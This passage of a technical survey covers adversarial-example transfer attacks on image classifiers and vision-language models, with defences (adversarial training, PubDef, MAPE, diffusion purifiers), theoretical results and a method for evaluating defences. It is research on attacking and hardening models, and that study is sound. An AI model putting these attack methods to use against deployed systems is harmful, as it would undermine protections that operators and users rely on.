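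This conclusion is too broad, because M-Attack and its successors also change only the image, yet they transfer to closed models whose projectors the attacker has never seen. The difference may lie in the attack's goal, which for M-Attack is to make one picture's encoding resemble that of another real picture. If the closed model's encoder responds in the same way, that model's projector already converts such encodings correctly, and the language model describes the other picture.

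An attack through a complete vision-language model can instead find an encoding that produces a chosen response only through that model's projector. Such an encoding may not match that of any real picture, and another projector may turn it into something harmless. This would explain why the two sets of results differ, but the studies also used different models, methods and measures of success. A fair test would run both kinds of attack on the same models with the same budget.

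## Defences that stop transfer, and what they leave open

According to the first-order formula, a defence can resist transferred examples by making the target less sensitive or by turning its gradient away from those of likely surrogates. Designers have tried both, and have also trained targets on other models' adversarial examples and cleaned images before classifying them. Most of these defences reduce transfer, but many fail when the attacker uses a better attack, a surrogate more like the target, or the target's own parameters.

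### Lower sensitivity

Adversarial training with PGD makes the target less sensitive to perturbations throughout the allowed budget, so it helps against white-box attacks as well as transfer. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer. More recent models do better. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested on ImageNet kept 85.8% accuracy under white-box PGD at 4/255. They tested only images that the model had labelled correctly before the attack and ran only ten attack steps, so its true robust accuracy is probably lower.

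The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary images. Sitawarin and colleagues ran 264 transfer attacks on the most robust RobustBench models that shared their own defence's architecture. On CIFAR-10, an undefended model labelled 96.3% of unaltered images correctly and the adversarially trained model 85.3%, which the most successful attack reduced to 68.8%. On ImageNet, the undefended model scored 80.4% and the adversarially trained model 63.0%, which fell to 36.2% under attack. These drops under attack are much larger than the averages Fenaux and colleagues reported, because half of the surrogates were robust and each figure is for the most successful attack.

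### Training on other models' examples

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training in 2017 to avoid the gradient masking that single-step adversarial training can cause. It uses several trained networks whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, the trainer picks either one of these or the network being trained, uses it to make single-step adversarial examples, and trains the new network on a mixture of these examples and ordinary images. Because the fixed networks don't change, the trainer can compute their gradients in advance.

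Tramèr and colleagues tested the resulting models on adversarial examples from a network not used in training. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the error rate on these examples was 3.9%, compared with 15.5% after ordinary single-step training. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained with two extra networks had an error rate of 30.0% under a direct single-step attack and 30.4% under a transferred one. After ordinary single-step training, the two rates differed by almost ten points.

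A third extra network brought the transferred rate down only to 29.6%, while the direct rate rose to 43.1%. The network's own examples made up a quarter of the adversarial training examples instead of a third. Ensemble training also left the networks about as vulnerable as before to direct attacks that took several steps or began with a random step. Tramèr and colleagues considered this weakness less serious when the attacker lacked the network's parameters, because examples from those stronger attacks transferred poorly at the time.

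Attacks designed for transfer soon changed that. Dong, Pang and colleagues observed in 2019 that defended networks base their decisions on different parts of the image than ordinary networks do, so a perturbation fitted closely to one ordinary network tends to fail against them. Their translation-invariant attack counters this by blurring the gradient, here over a 15-by-15-pixel square. The table gives the error rates of three ensemble-trained networks at 16/255, using only undefended networks as surrogates.

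| Attack | Surrogates | Inception v3, two extra networks | Inception v3, three extra networks | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Inception v3 | 15.6% | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Diverse inputs | Inception v3 | 24.2% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| Diverse inputs with blurring | Inception v3 | 46.9% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| Diverse inputs | Four networks | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Diverse inputs with blurring | Four networks | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

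The same three networks had looked fairly safe, but the strongest attack fooled them on about four images in five, although the attacker still knew nothing about their defence. Blurring and the additional surrogates each contributed a large part of the increase in the attack's success. The attack also fooled five other defences on 79.8% to 83.4% of images, for an average of 82% over all eight. The five included random resizing and padding, and the denoiser that had won the 2017 defence competition.

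Both kinds of ensemble-trained network were trained against single-step attacks only, so their low error rates under similar attacks were poor evidence of robustness to attacks that averaged gradients over steps, image copies and surrogates.

### Networks trained to disagree

DVERGE (2020) and TRS (2021) defend with an ensemble of networks trained to be diverse. The diversity is meant to make an attack that fools one member fail on another, so that the ensemble still gives the right label.

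The first-order formula shows how much disagreement between networks can help. Suppose three networks have perpendicular input gradients, each of norm 4. The gradient of their average loss has norm 4/√3, or about 2.3, so the best step with an L2 budget of 0.5 raises the average loss by about 1.15, compared with 2.0 for a single network. The ensemble is harder to fool, but an attacker who has all three networks can still attack them together. Even with perpendicular gradients, which are rare in real networks, protection grows only with the square root of the number of networks.

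Sitawarin and colleagues added adversarial training to both ensembles and compared them with their own defence, PubDef, using the 264 transfer attacks. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under the most successful attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
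| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% / 59.6% | 6.3% / 2.1% | – |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | – |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, neither the TRS ensemble nor the DVERGE ensemble resisted transfer as well as a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, TRS did better than that network by about six points. DVERGE was designed for CIFAR-10, and Sitawarin and colleagues had trouble training it on CIFAR-100, so its result there is weak evidence about the idea behind it. They lacked the resources to train either ensemble on ImageNet.

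### Resistance to public models

PubDef achieves its high figures by defending against fewer attackers. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the model's owner already keeps the parameters secret, limits queries and watches for suspicious ones. PubDef aims to stop the attacker who can still download a public model for the same task, make an adversarial example on it and submit the result.

They describe the contest as a game. The attacker picks a public surrogate and an attack method, so four surrogates and one method, PGD, give four possible attacks. In the simplest version, the defender trains four models, one against each attack, and picks one at random for each input. Each model does well against its own attack but may do badly against the others. If both players choose their probabilities optimally, the defender's expected accuracy is 73.0%.

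The defender can do better by training one model against all four attacks. The model's parameters θ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{i}\pi_i\,L(\theta,x^{\mathrm{adv}}_i,y)\right]$$

where $x^{\mathrm{adv}}_i$ is the example that attack $i$ makes from image $x$, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the attacker uses that attack. With equal probabilities, the resulting model kept between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against the four attacks. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategies for this version of the game, so PubDef uses approximations. In most cases, training on one randomly chosen attack at each step works as well as anything more elaborate.

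This loss resembles that of ordinary adversarial training, but the adversarial examples come from other models and do not depend on θ, so the trainer can make them once and reuse them. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that PubDef needs about half the computation of PGD training over 50 passes through the training data.

The choice of surrogates matters more than their number. On CIFAR-10, the defence used one model from each of four groups: ordinary models, models adversarially trained under L∞, models adversarially trained under L2, and models trained to tolerate corruptions such as blur. Leaving out the L2 model reduced accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained one reduced it by 31.7. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point.

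The 264 attacks combine 24 public models with 11 attack methods. On CIFAR-10, PubDef trained against only four of these combinations, but its accuracy fell just from 90.3% on the attacks it had trained against to 88.6% on the worst of all 264. On ImageNet it fell from 70.6% to 63.0%, though the paper's text gives the latter as 62.3%. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are less varied than they look. Perturbations made on different L∞-trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, far higher than unrelated directions would have.

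Even for this limited group of attackers, 88.6% is an upper bound on accuracy, because it counts only the single most successful attack. Using whichever of the 264 attacks works best on each image could lower it. The researchers also tried attacking four public models together, but this was less successful, leaving 91.7% accuracy.

Under white-box PGD, PubDef's accuracy falls to 0%. By the strict definition it therefore has no robustness at all, and its protection depends on these restrictions on the attacker:

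- The attacker does not have the target's parameters. If the owner installs the model on customers' devices, someone may extract them.
- The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a network. This rules out the substitutes of Papernot and colleagues, as well as LGV, which needs only a few extra epochs of training on a public model.
- The attacker cannot submit a long series of queries.
- The attacker keeps to an L∞ budget, since Sitawarin and colleagues did not test other kinds of change.

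In their tests without the query limit, an attack that used the target's output probabilities reduced PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8% after 1,000 queries. Adding random noise to every input, an existing defence against query attacks, raised accuracy under attack to 79.8% but reduced ordinary accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. An adversarially trained model with the same noise did almost as well under attack, at 78.9%, but had lower ordinary accuracy, at 85.0%.

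### A closer surrogate

PubDef's tests don't show what an attacker could do with a private surrogate. A newer defence of the same type, described in *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea. It puts a second network in front of the classifier. This network estimates the perturbation in an image and subtracts it, and the classifier labels what remains.

They train this cleaning network on adversarial examples made with classifiers of ten public architectures. They keep the classifiers fixed and adjust the network until the classifiers label the cleaned images correctly. After each batch, a scheduling rule picks the classifier for the next examples, favouring one that has rarely been used and whose outputs differ strongly from those of the last. This should stop the network from specialising in one classifier's perturbations.

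The table gives MAPE's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small images in 100 classes, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The cleaning network feeds a ResNet-34 classifier, and each range covers several attack methods.

| What the attacker uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% |
| Undefended convolutional networks, including the same ResNet-34 | 68.8% to 75.3% |
| An undefended vision transformer | 64.3% to 65.9% |
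| A separately trained copy of the whole defended system | 51.3% to 63.6% |
| The defended system itself, one step | 22.0% |
| The defended system itself, many steps | 0.1% to 2.3% |

MAPE lost almost no accuracy to adversarial examples made on undefended convolutional surrogates. On CIFAR-10, too, its accuracy was about 95% both with and without such attacks. Examples made on the vision transformer reduced MAPE's accuracy more than those from the convolutional surrogates, although they were much less harmful to the undefended ResNet-34. All the classifiers used to train MAPE were convolutional, so the transformer's perturbations were less like those it was trained on.

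An attacker who trains their own copy of the defended system does even better, without access to the target's parameters. Adversarial training did worse than MAPE in this test, with 29.0% to 32.3% accuracy, but kept at least 15% under the many-step white-box attack. Liu, Xie and colleagues say that failure under white-box attack is common to defences built to resist transfer. They suggest combining MAPE with adversarial training, but have not yet tested this.

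### Purifiers that fail together

MAPE is a form of purification. Other purifiers blur the image, compress it, or use a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic images. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the input and then removes it step by step, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues placed each of eight purifiers in front of the same undefended ResNet-50. They compared three ways of making adversarial examples with PGD at 4/255: attacking the classifier alone, attacking through a Gaussian filter and the classifier, and attacking through a lightweight diffusion purifier and the classifier. The lightweight purifier removes noise in only three steps, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. The researchers averaged the gradient over five random draws at each of 40 attack steps.

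| Purifier protecting the target | Classifier alone | Through Gaussian filter | Through lightweight diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian filter | 32.8% | (100.0%) | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 39.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.8% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 54.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 7.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 10.6% | 69.6% |
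| SSNI | 6.2% | 16.2% | 91.2% |

The last five purifiers use diffusion. The figures are error rates, and the one in brackets is a white-box result. Without an attack, the purifiers caused errors on 2.2% to 13.0% of the images.

Examples made through the lightweight diffusion purifier fooled the eight protected systems on an average of 79.5% of images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report an average of 80.4%, which also includes the ResNet-50 without a purifier. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image. A defender who chose among the eight purifiers at random would gain little, because the expected error rate would still be 79.5%.

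Transfer in the other direction was weak. Examples made through the Gaussian filter fooled four of the five diffusion purifiers on 7.8% to 16.2% of images, not much more often than examples made on the classifier alone. They fooled MimicDiffusion on 54.8%, but it was already the weakest of the five against the plain attack. Transfer was probably weak because a simple filter leaves many kinds of perturbation intact, and the attack relies on some that a diffusion model would remove. Perturbations that survive a diffusion purifier usually survive a filter as well.

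The older workaround, which computes the gradient as if the purifier returned the image unchanged, also did poorly here because diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even ordinary images. It produced an error rate of only 15.8% on DiffPure.

The surrogate and the target always used the same classifier in this experiment, which favours the attacker. Sharing a classifier isn't enough for success, since attacks transferred weakly from filters to diffusion purifiers. But the experiment didn't measure how far the 79.5% would fall if the attacker also had to guess the classifier.

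### Tasks on which transfer cannot be stopped

These results all concern particular defences, and a better one might still be found. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) ask whether there are tasks for which no defence is possible. They measure the attacker's and defender's resources by circuit size, roughly the number of elementary operations each can perform.

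Their definition of a "transferable attack" involves no surrogate and no perturbation budget. The attacker may submit any inputs, as long as these look natural. Write $e$ for a small error rate. An attacker has a transferable attack on a task if three conditions hold:

1. A defender with the permitted resources can learn a model that gets at most a share $e$ of natural inputs wrong.
2. Every defender with those resources gets more than a share $2e$ of the attacker's inputs wrong.
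3. No such defender can tell the attacker's inputs from natural ones noticeably better than by guessing.

The third condition does the job of the budget, since it stops the attacker from winning with obviously strange inputs. Their main theorem concerns any classification task that a circuit of size $S$ can learn to error $e$, where $e$ is below one half. At least one of the following must exist:

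- **A watermark.** An owner with resources $S$ can publish an accurate model and keep a set of natural-looking inputs on which anyone with resources well below $\sqrt{S}$ fails, even with the model in hand. Someone with resources $S$ could still answer them correctly, for example by training a model from scratch. The owner can use these inputs to prove that a copied model is theirs.
- **A defence.** A defender with resources of about $S$ can publish an accurate model and detect attacks on it. Any attacker with resources well below $\sqrt{S}$ either causes errors on at most a share $7e$ of the inputs or is detected.
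- **A transferable attack.** An attacker with resources $S$ can fool every defender with resources $S$.

"Well below $\sqrt{S}$" means asymptotically smaller than $\sqrt{S}/\log S$. The formal version guarantees a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack only for a certain proportion of input sizes, not for every large size. The proof treats the problem as a game whose strategies are all the circuits of the permitted sizes. A good strategy for answering watermark inputs can be turned into a defence. If none exists, the attacker's best strategy gives a watermark or a transferable attack.

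The theorem suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a computing budget of about $T^2$ is enough to build a defence against an attacker with budget $T$, if the task allows one.

Many simple tasks allow a defence. Głuch and colleagues prove that one exists, even against attackers with unlimited computation, whenever the correct labelling comes from a class of bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way, so a low value means the class is simple. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack yields two kinds of data that are easy to generate and very different, yet impossible to tell apart efficiently. Such pairs are a basic tool in cryptography.

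### An attack built from public-key encryption

The original example of a transferable attack, by Głuch and colleagues, used fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) need only ordinary public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a bit with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Encryption is randomised, so the same bit looks different each time it is encrypted, and nobody can recover it by encrypting 0 and 1 and comparing the results with the original ciphertext.

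Each natural input in the task has three parts: the public key, a bit in plain form, and the same bit in encrypted form. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted. The task is easy to learn because a model only has to copy the plain bit.

An attacker encrypts a random bit $y$ and puts an independent random bit $y'$ in the plain position. The correct label is still $y$.

| | Plain bit | Encrypted bit and correct label | Answer from copying the plain bit |
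|---|---|---|---|
| Natural input | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Natural input | 1 | 1 | Right |
| Attacker's input | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Attacker's input | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
| Attacker's input | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| Attacker's input | 1 | 1 | Right |

The attacker's four combinations are equally likely, so copying fails half the time. No other efficient method does noticeably better, because the plain bit now carries no information about the label, and predicting the label from the rest of the input would mean breaking the encryption.

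The defender can't detect the attack either. Suppose a detector flagged natural inputs at a rate $p$ and inputs with mismatched bits at a rate $p + 0.2$. A codebreaker with an encrypted bit could put a random bit beside it and run the detector. If the detector stays silent, the codebreaker guesses that the bits match, and if it raises a flag, that they differ. This guess is right with probability

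$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12(p+0.2)=0.6$$

No efficient method can guess right 60% of the time against secure encryption, so no efficient detector can work this well. The same calculation rules out any noticeable difference in flag rates.

Every efficient defender therefore fails on about half of the attacker's inputs, whatever its architecture or training. The attacker needs no surrogate and hardly any computation. The plain bit is a non-robust feature in the sense used earlier, because it predicts the label perfectly on natural data but the attacker can reverse it by flipping that one bit. The encrypted bit is reliable, but no efficient model can decode it.

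Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss show how to add this weakness to any classification task with two labels. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, for example, each photograph comes with a public key and an encrypted 0. The correct label is the usual one if the encrypted bit is 0 and the opposite one if it is 1. Natural inputs therefore keep their usual labels, and learning is no harder than before. An attacker can make the correct label unpredictable without changing the photograph by replacing the encrypted 0 with an encrypted random bit.

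If the encryption is secure, the construction shows that a task can be easy to learn but impossible to defend. These tasks are artificial, however, and the construction doesn't show that ordinary photographs contain information hidden in this way.

Gluch and colleagues also simplify the earlier theorem by removing the watermark option when one side has roughly the square of the other's resources. Every learnable classification task then has either a transferable attack or a defence. But the guarantees are weak. In one version, the attack option guarantees at least 10% errors, with flag rates that differ by at most 0.01. The defence option guarantees either at most 25% errors on the attacker's inputs or flag rates that differ by at least 0.00005, and a difference that small would be of little use to someone running a real detector.

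### Computing after the input arrives

A task may have neither an attack nor a defence when its questions have many valid answers, as in text generation. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct such a task, for a resource gap just below quadratic and under stronger cryptographic assumptions.

Each question has a level, which records how far someone has carried a long computation that parallel work cannot speed up. A valid answer must advance the level by at least its square root, so a question at level 100 requires an answer at level 110 or higher. An attacker with access to a published model can feed the model's answers back to it as new questions until they reach a level the model cannot continue from. The attacker then encrypts that question so the defender can't see its unusual level. This attack works against every fixed model within the resource limit.

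A defender who computes after receiving the question can avoid the failure. The question already contains the work done so far, and the defender needs only about $\sqrt{S}$ more steps, even when the question is encrypted. This defender withstands every attacker of the permitted size, so no transferable attack exists on this task.

Diffusion purifiers also compute after the input arrives, but the proof doesn't apply to them. For classification tasks, Gluch and colleagues show that a defender can convert this kind of active defence into a fixed model with a detector, using roughly as much compute as training and answering combined. The detector compares the labels given by the active defence and the fixed model. Each input has only one correct label, so if the two labels differ, at least one is wrong.

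## How to test whether a defence stops transfer

A transfer test compares how often adversarial examples made on a surrogate fool a defended model with how often a white-box attack on the model itself does. Carlini and colleagues included the test in the checklist of their 2019 guide as a way to confirm that a defence breaks transferability. They chose each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several published evaluations that turned out to be wrong, but they warn that passing every item doesn't prove a defence sound.

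### The procedure

The tester needs the complete defended model, surrogate models, a set of labelled images, and the norm and budget of the attacks that the defence is claimed to withstand.

1. Choose the surrogates. Carlini and colleagues advise starting with a model as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an ordinary network, the network without those layers is worth trying. They also recommend a strong adversarially trained model, and attacking several surrogates at once.
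2. Keep the images that the target and all the surrogates label correctly without an attack.
3. Attack the surrogates within the budget, aiming for high-confidence examples. Check that the attack fools the surrogates themselves.
4. Submit the examples to the complete defended model, including any filter or detector. Submit them also to an undefended model that did not serve as a surrogate. If they rarely fool that one, they are too weak to test anything.
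5. Run the strongest available white-box attack on the defended model, with the same images and budget.
6. Compare the two attacks image by image.

For 1,000 images, the last step might produce these made-up counts:

| | White-box attack succeeded | White-box attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred example succeeded | 80 | 40 |
| Transferred example failed | 220 | 660 |

The white-box attack fooled the model on 30% of the images and the transferred examples fooled it on 12%, so the averages look normal. But on 40 images the transferred example succeeded where the white-box attack failed, so the white-box attack missed an adversarial example that was within the budget, and the tester should find out why. At least one of the attacks succeeded on 34% of the images, so robust accuracy on this set is at most 66%, not the 70% measured with the white-box attack alone.

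Step 2 keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the attack's score. Wang, Ge and colleagues count every wrong label after an attack as a success, even if the model had also mislabelled the original image. Suppose a model mislabels 38% of unaltered images and 40% of attacked ones. By their count, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. But if the original mistakes remain, the attack changed only 2 of every 62 correct labels.

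In experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, a classifier protected by the diffusion purifier DiffPure had a 6.0% error rate on adversarial examples made using the classifier without the purifier, only about one percentage point above its 4.8% on unaltered images.

Images that several models all label correctly are probably easier than average, which is a drawback of testing only on them. If the claimed accuracy is for a whole test set, the tester has to check it on the whole set.

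### What each result permits one to conclude

In the table, "too many" images means more than the defence's claimed robust accuracy allows.

| Transferred examples | White-box attack | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool too many images | Fools too many images | The claim is false, and the defence does not stop transfer. | An undefended classifier presented as robust |
| Fool too many images | Stays within the claim | The claim is false, and the white-box attack was too weak. | "Ensemble everything everywhere", as its designers tested it |
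| Stay within the claim | Fools too many images | A claim of white-box robustness is false. The defence may still stop attackers who have only surrogates like those tested. | PubDef |
| Stay within the claim | Stays within the claim | The claim survives, but a better attack or surrogate could still refute it. | Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B |

The main warning sign is a transfer attack that beats the white-box attack, since a white-box attacker could have submitted the same images.

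Gradient masking is a common cause, but the white-box attack may also have stopped too early. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. One was an ensemble of networks trained to disagree about the less likely labels. Its designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step attack with a maximum perturbation of 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack lowered it to 0%.

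A white-box attack that does only slightly better than a transfer attack is also suspicious. Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen, blends the input with other images, averages the classifier's logits over the blends and takes the label from the average. Its designers first used a transfer attack, making examples on the same classifier without the blending. The defended model kept 63.4% accuracy on these examples. The designers then built an attack specifically for the defence, but it lowered accuracy only to about 57%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found the small gap suspicious, since knowing the defence should help an attacker much more.

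The source code revealed the mistake in the designers' attack, which averaged several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had worked poorly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending procedure at every step. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the classifier's 42.5% without blending.

Transfer tests can also miss a broken defence. One defence compressed and reconstructed each MNIST digit before classifying it. Its designers tested it only with adversarial examples made on the classifier alone, and claimed over 75% accuracy with up to 55 pixels changed. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together, they needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels to fool the defence, about the same as for an undefended network.

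The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is useless beyond a very small region. The designers tested transfer from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack without access to the target. But such a copy has the same jagged loss, so it is a poor surrogate. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

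Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Fenaux and colleagues found that transfer attacks now succeed much more often against undefended CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but the rule is still a reasonable caution for smaller budgets.

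When neither attack succeeds, Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks on the attacks themselves:

- Double the number of steps. If success rises, the attack had not finished.
- Raise the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. An L∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image plain grey, so a model that still does better than guessing there is defeating the search.
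- Try random noise of the permitted size, and attacks that use no gradients. If either finds examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs work.

### How the budget changes the result

Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran seven attacks on a standard ResNet-50. The table gives the average success of these attacks on three other undefended classifiers.

| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 |
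|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

At 4/255, all seven attacks fooled the ResNet-50 on at least 94% of images, so the drop from the first column to the second happened in the transfer. Even against OPS, the three undefended classifiers kept about 86% accuracy at this budget. A paper could have reported the same figure as a success for a defence that did nothing, which is why step 4 includes an undefended model.

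Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the success at 16/255 may come from damage to the image rather than from weaknesses the models share. They also point out that success depends heavily on the surrogate. PGD examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B at 16/255 fooled undefended classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for examples made on the standard ResNet-50.

The drop at 4/255 could occur even if the models share the same weakness, because by the first-order formula a quarter of the budget raises the target's loss by only about a quarter as much. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that damage was the cause. The low success rates for a chosen label are better evidence, because damage would rarely produce that particular label. But chosen labels are also harder to transfer for other reasons, and some of these attacks often failed to produce them even on the surrogate,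 a ResNet-50, where AWT succeeded only 13.6% of the time.

Random noise of the same size is a further control, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. A perturbation can be concentrated on the object in the picture in a way that random noise isn't, so it helps to look at the images as well.

The cause of an error matters less than the perturbation budget when judging a defence. If a defence claims to be robust at 16/255, every wrong label at 16/255 counts against it, whether or not damage to the image caused the error.

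A budget that is too large also hides differences between defences. At 4/255, the error rates of the eight purifiers from the previous section varied widely on examples made through the lightweight diffusion purifier. At 8/255 they ranged only from 97.0% to 100%, and at 16/255 every purifier failed on every image.

### Examples outside the claimed budget

Mądry and colleagues released an adversarially trained MNIST model and invited others to attack it with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, set that limit aside. They made examples on three undefended networks with an attack called EAD, which minimises

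$$c\cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the margin function of Carlini and Wagner with its parameter κ, and $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. This extra term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. The table counts any wrong label as a success and averages distances over the successful examples.

| Attack | Success on the defended model | Mean L2 distance | Mean L∞ distance |
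|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 13.3 | 0.80 |

Raising κ from 10 to 30 more than doubled the success rate, but all the mean L∞ distances are far above 0.3, so the results don't refute the defence's claim. Carlini and colleagues cite this study as an example of useful work that deliberately tests a defence beyond the limits of its claim.

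Sharma and Chen show that L∞ is a poor measure of visible change. At the same mean L∞ distance of 0.80, the PGD examples had an L2 distance five times that of the EAD examples. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. So the PGD attack typically changed a digit by more than it would take to replace it with an image of a different digit.

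The mean L∞ distance did stay below 0.3 in one of Sharma and Chen's tests, at 0.16. That test used Carlini and Wagner's attack with a single surrogate and κ = 10, and the attack succeeded on 1.8% of digits. A model that Sharma and Chen trained in the same way as the target got 1.84% of unaltered digits wrong, so these successes may well be ordinary mistakes.

### How confidence changes the result

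Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, tested a defence called Target Training, which gives every class a decoy class. Each training image appears twice, so a cat image is labelled "cat" once and "decoy cat" once. The network learns to split its probability about evenly between the two classes, and the defence adds the two probabilities together before choosing a label. An attack that searches for the nearest change of label soon reaches "decoy cat" and stops, so the defence still labels the image "cat".

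The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The transferred examples come from the undefended network in the second column.

| Attack | Undefended network | Target Training, white-box | Target Training, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2, κ = 0 | 8.8% | 85.6% | 69.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞, κ = 0 | 42.0% | 84.2% | 76.6% |
| DeepFool | 9.2% | 86.6% | 74.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2, κ = 40 | 8.5% | 77.7% | 34.7% |
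| PGD, 8/255 | 32.7% | 76.3% | 36.8% |

The attacks in the first three rows look for the smallest change that works, so their examples barely cross the undefended network's decision boundary and transfer less well. Lindqvist concludes that Target Training stops transfer for these attacks but does not stop it for PGD or κ = 40 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it kept over 92% accuracy against both. Testing only κ = 0 on CIFAR-10 would have made the defence look much better than it is.

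Transfer did more damage than the white-box attack in all five rows of the table, which is the main warning sign and one that Lindqvist does not discuss. This held even in the last two rows, where Lindqvist had trained the defence on the attack's own examples for the white-box results. The decoys probably misled the white-box attacks, whereas the transferred examples were computed on the undefended network, which has none. An attacker who knew the defence could stop the decoys from misleading the search by adding each class to its decoy before computing the loss.

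Only the PGD row gives an upper bound on robust accuracy for a stated budget, because the attack with κ = 40 has no limit on the size of the change. The defended network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 36.8%, and probably much lower, because this PGD attack took only seven steps and left even the undefended network with 32.7% accuracy. The attack fooled the defended network almost as often as the undefended network it was designed for.

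### The normalised rate

A robust target resists transfer and white-box attacks alike, so a low transfer rate doesn't reveal whether it shares weaknesses with the surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore divide one rate by the other:

$$\text{normalised rate} = \frac{\text{transfer success rate on the target}}{\text{white-box success rate on the target}}$$

At 4/255, PGD examples made on the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the adversarially trained ViT-B on 13.6% of images. A white-box attack on ViT-B succeeded on 42.0%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a normalised rate of 0.32. Among the vision-language systems with robust encoders, the transfer rate from FARE to SimCLIP was lower, at 11.6%, but the normalised rate was higher, at 0.91.

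A weak white-box attack in the denominator inflates the normalised rate. With OPS instead of PGD, the transfer rate from Swin-B to ViT-B hardly changes, at 13.8%. But white-box OPS succeeds on only 17.4% of images on ViT-B, so the normalised rate rises to 0.79. The denominator should come from the strongest white-box attack available. If a defence masks its gradients so well that the white-box attack never succeeds, the normalised rate is undefined.

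A normalised rate above 1 is again a warning sign. At 16/255, examples made through the robust encoder TeCoA fooled the SimCLIP system on 34.8% of 500 questions, while the white-box attack succeeded on 33.2%, giving a ratio of 1.05. The transferred images therefore fooled the system on at least eight questions where the white-box attack failed. The difference is small, but it shows that the white-box figure was not the worst case.

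### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

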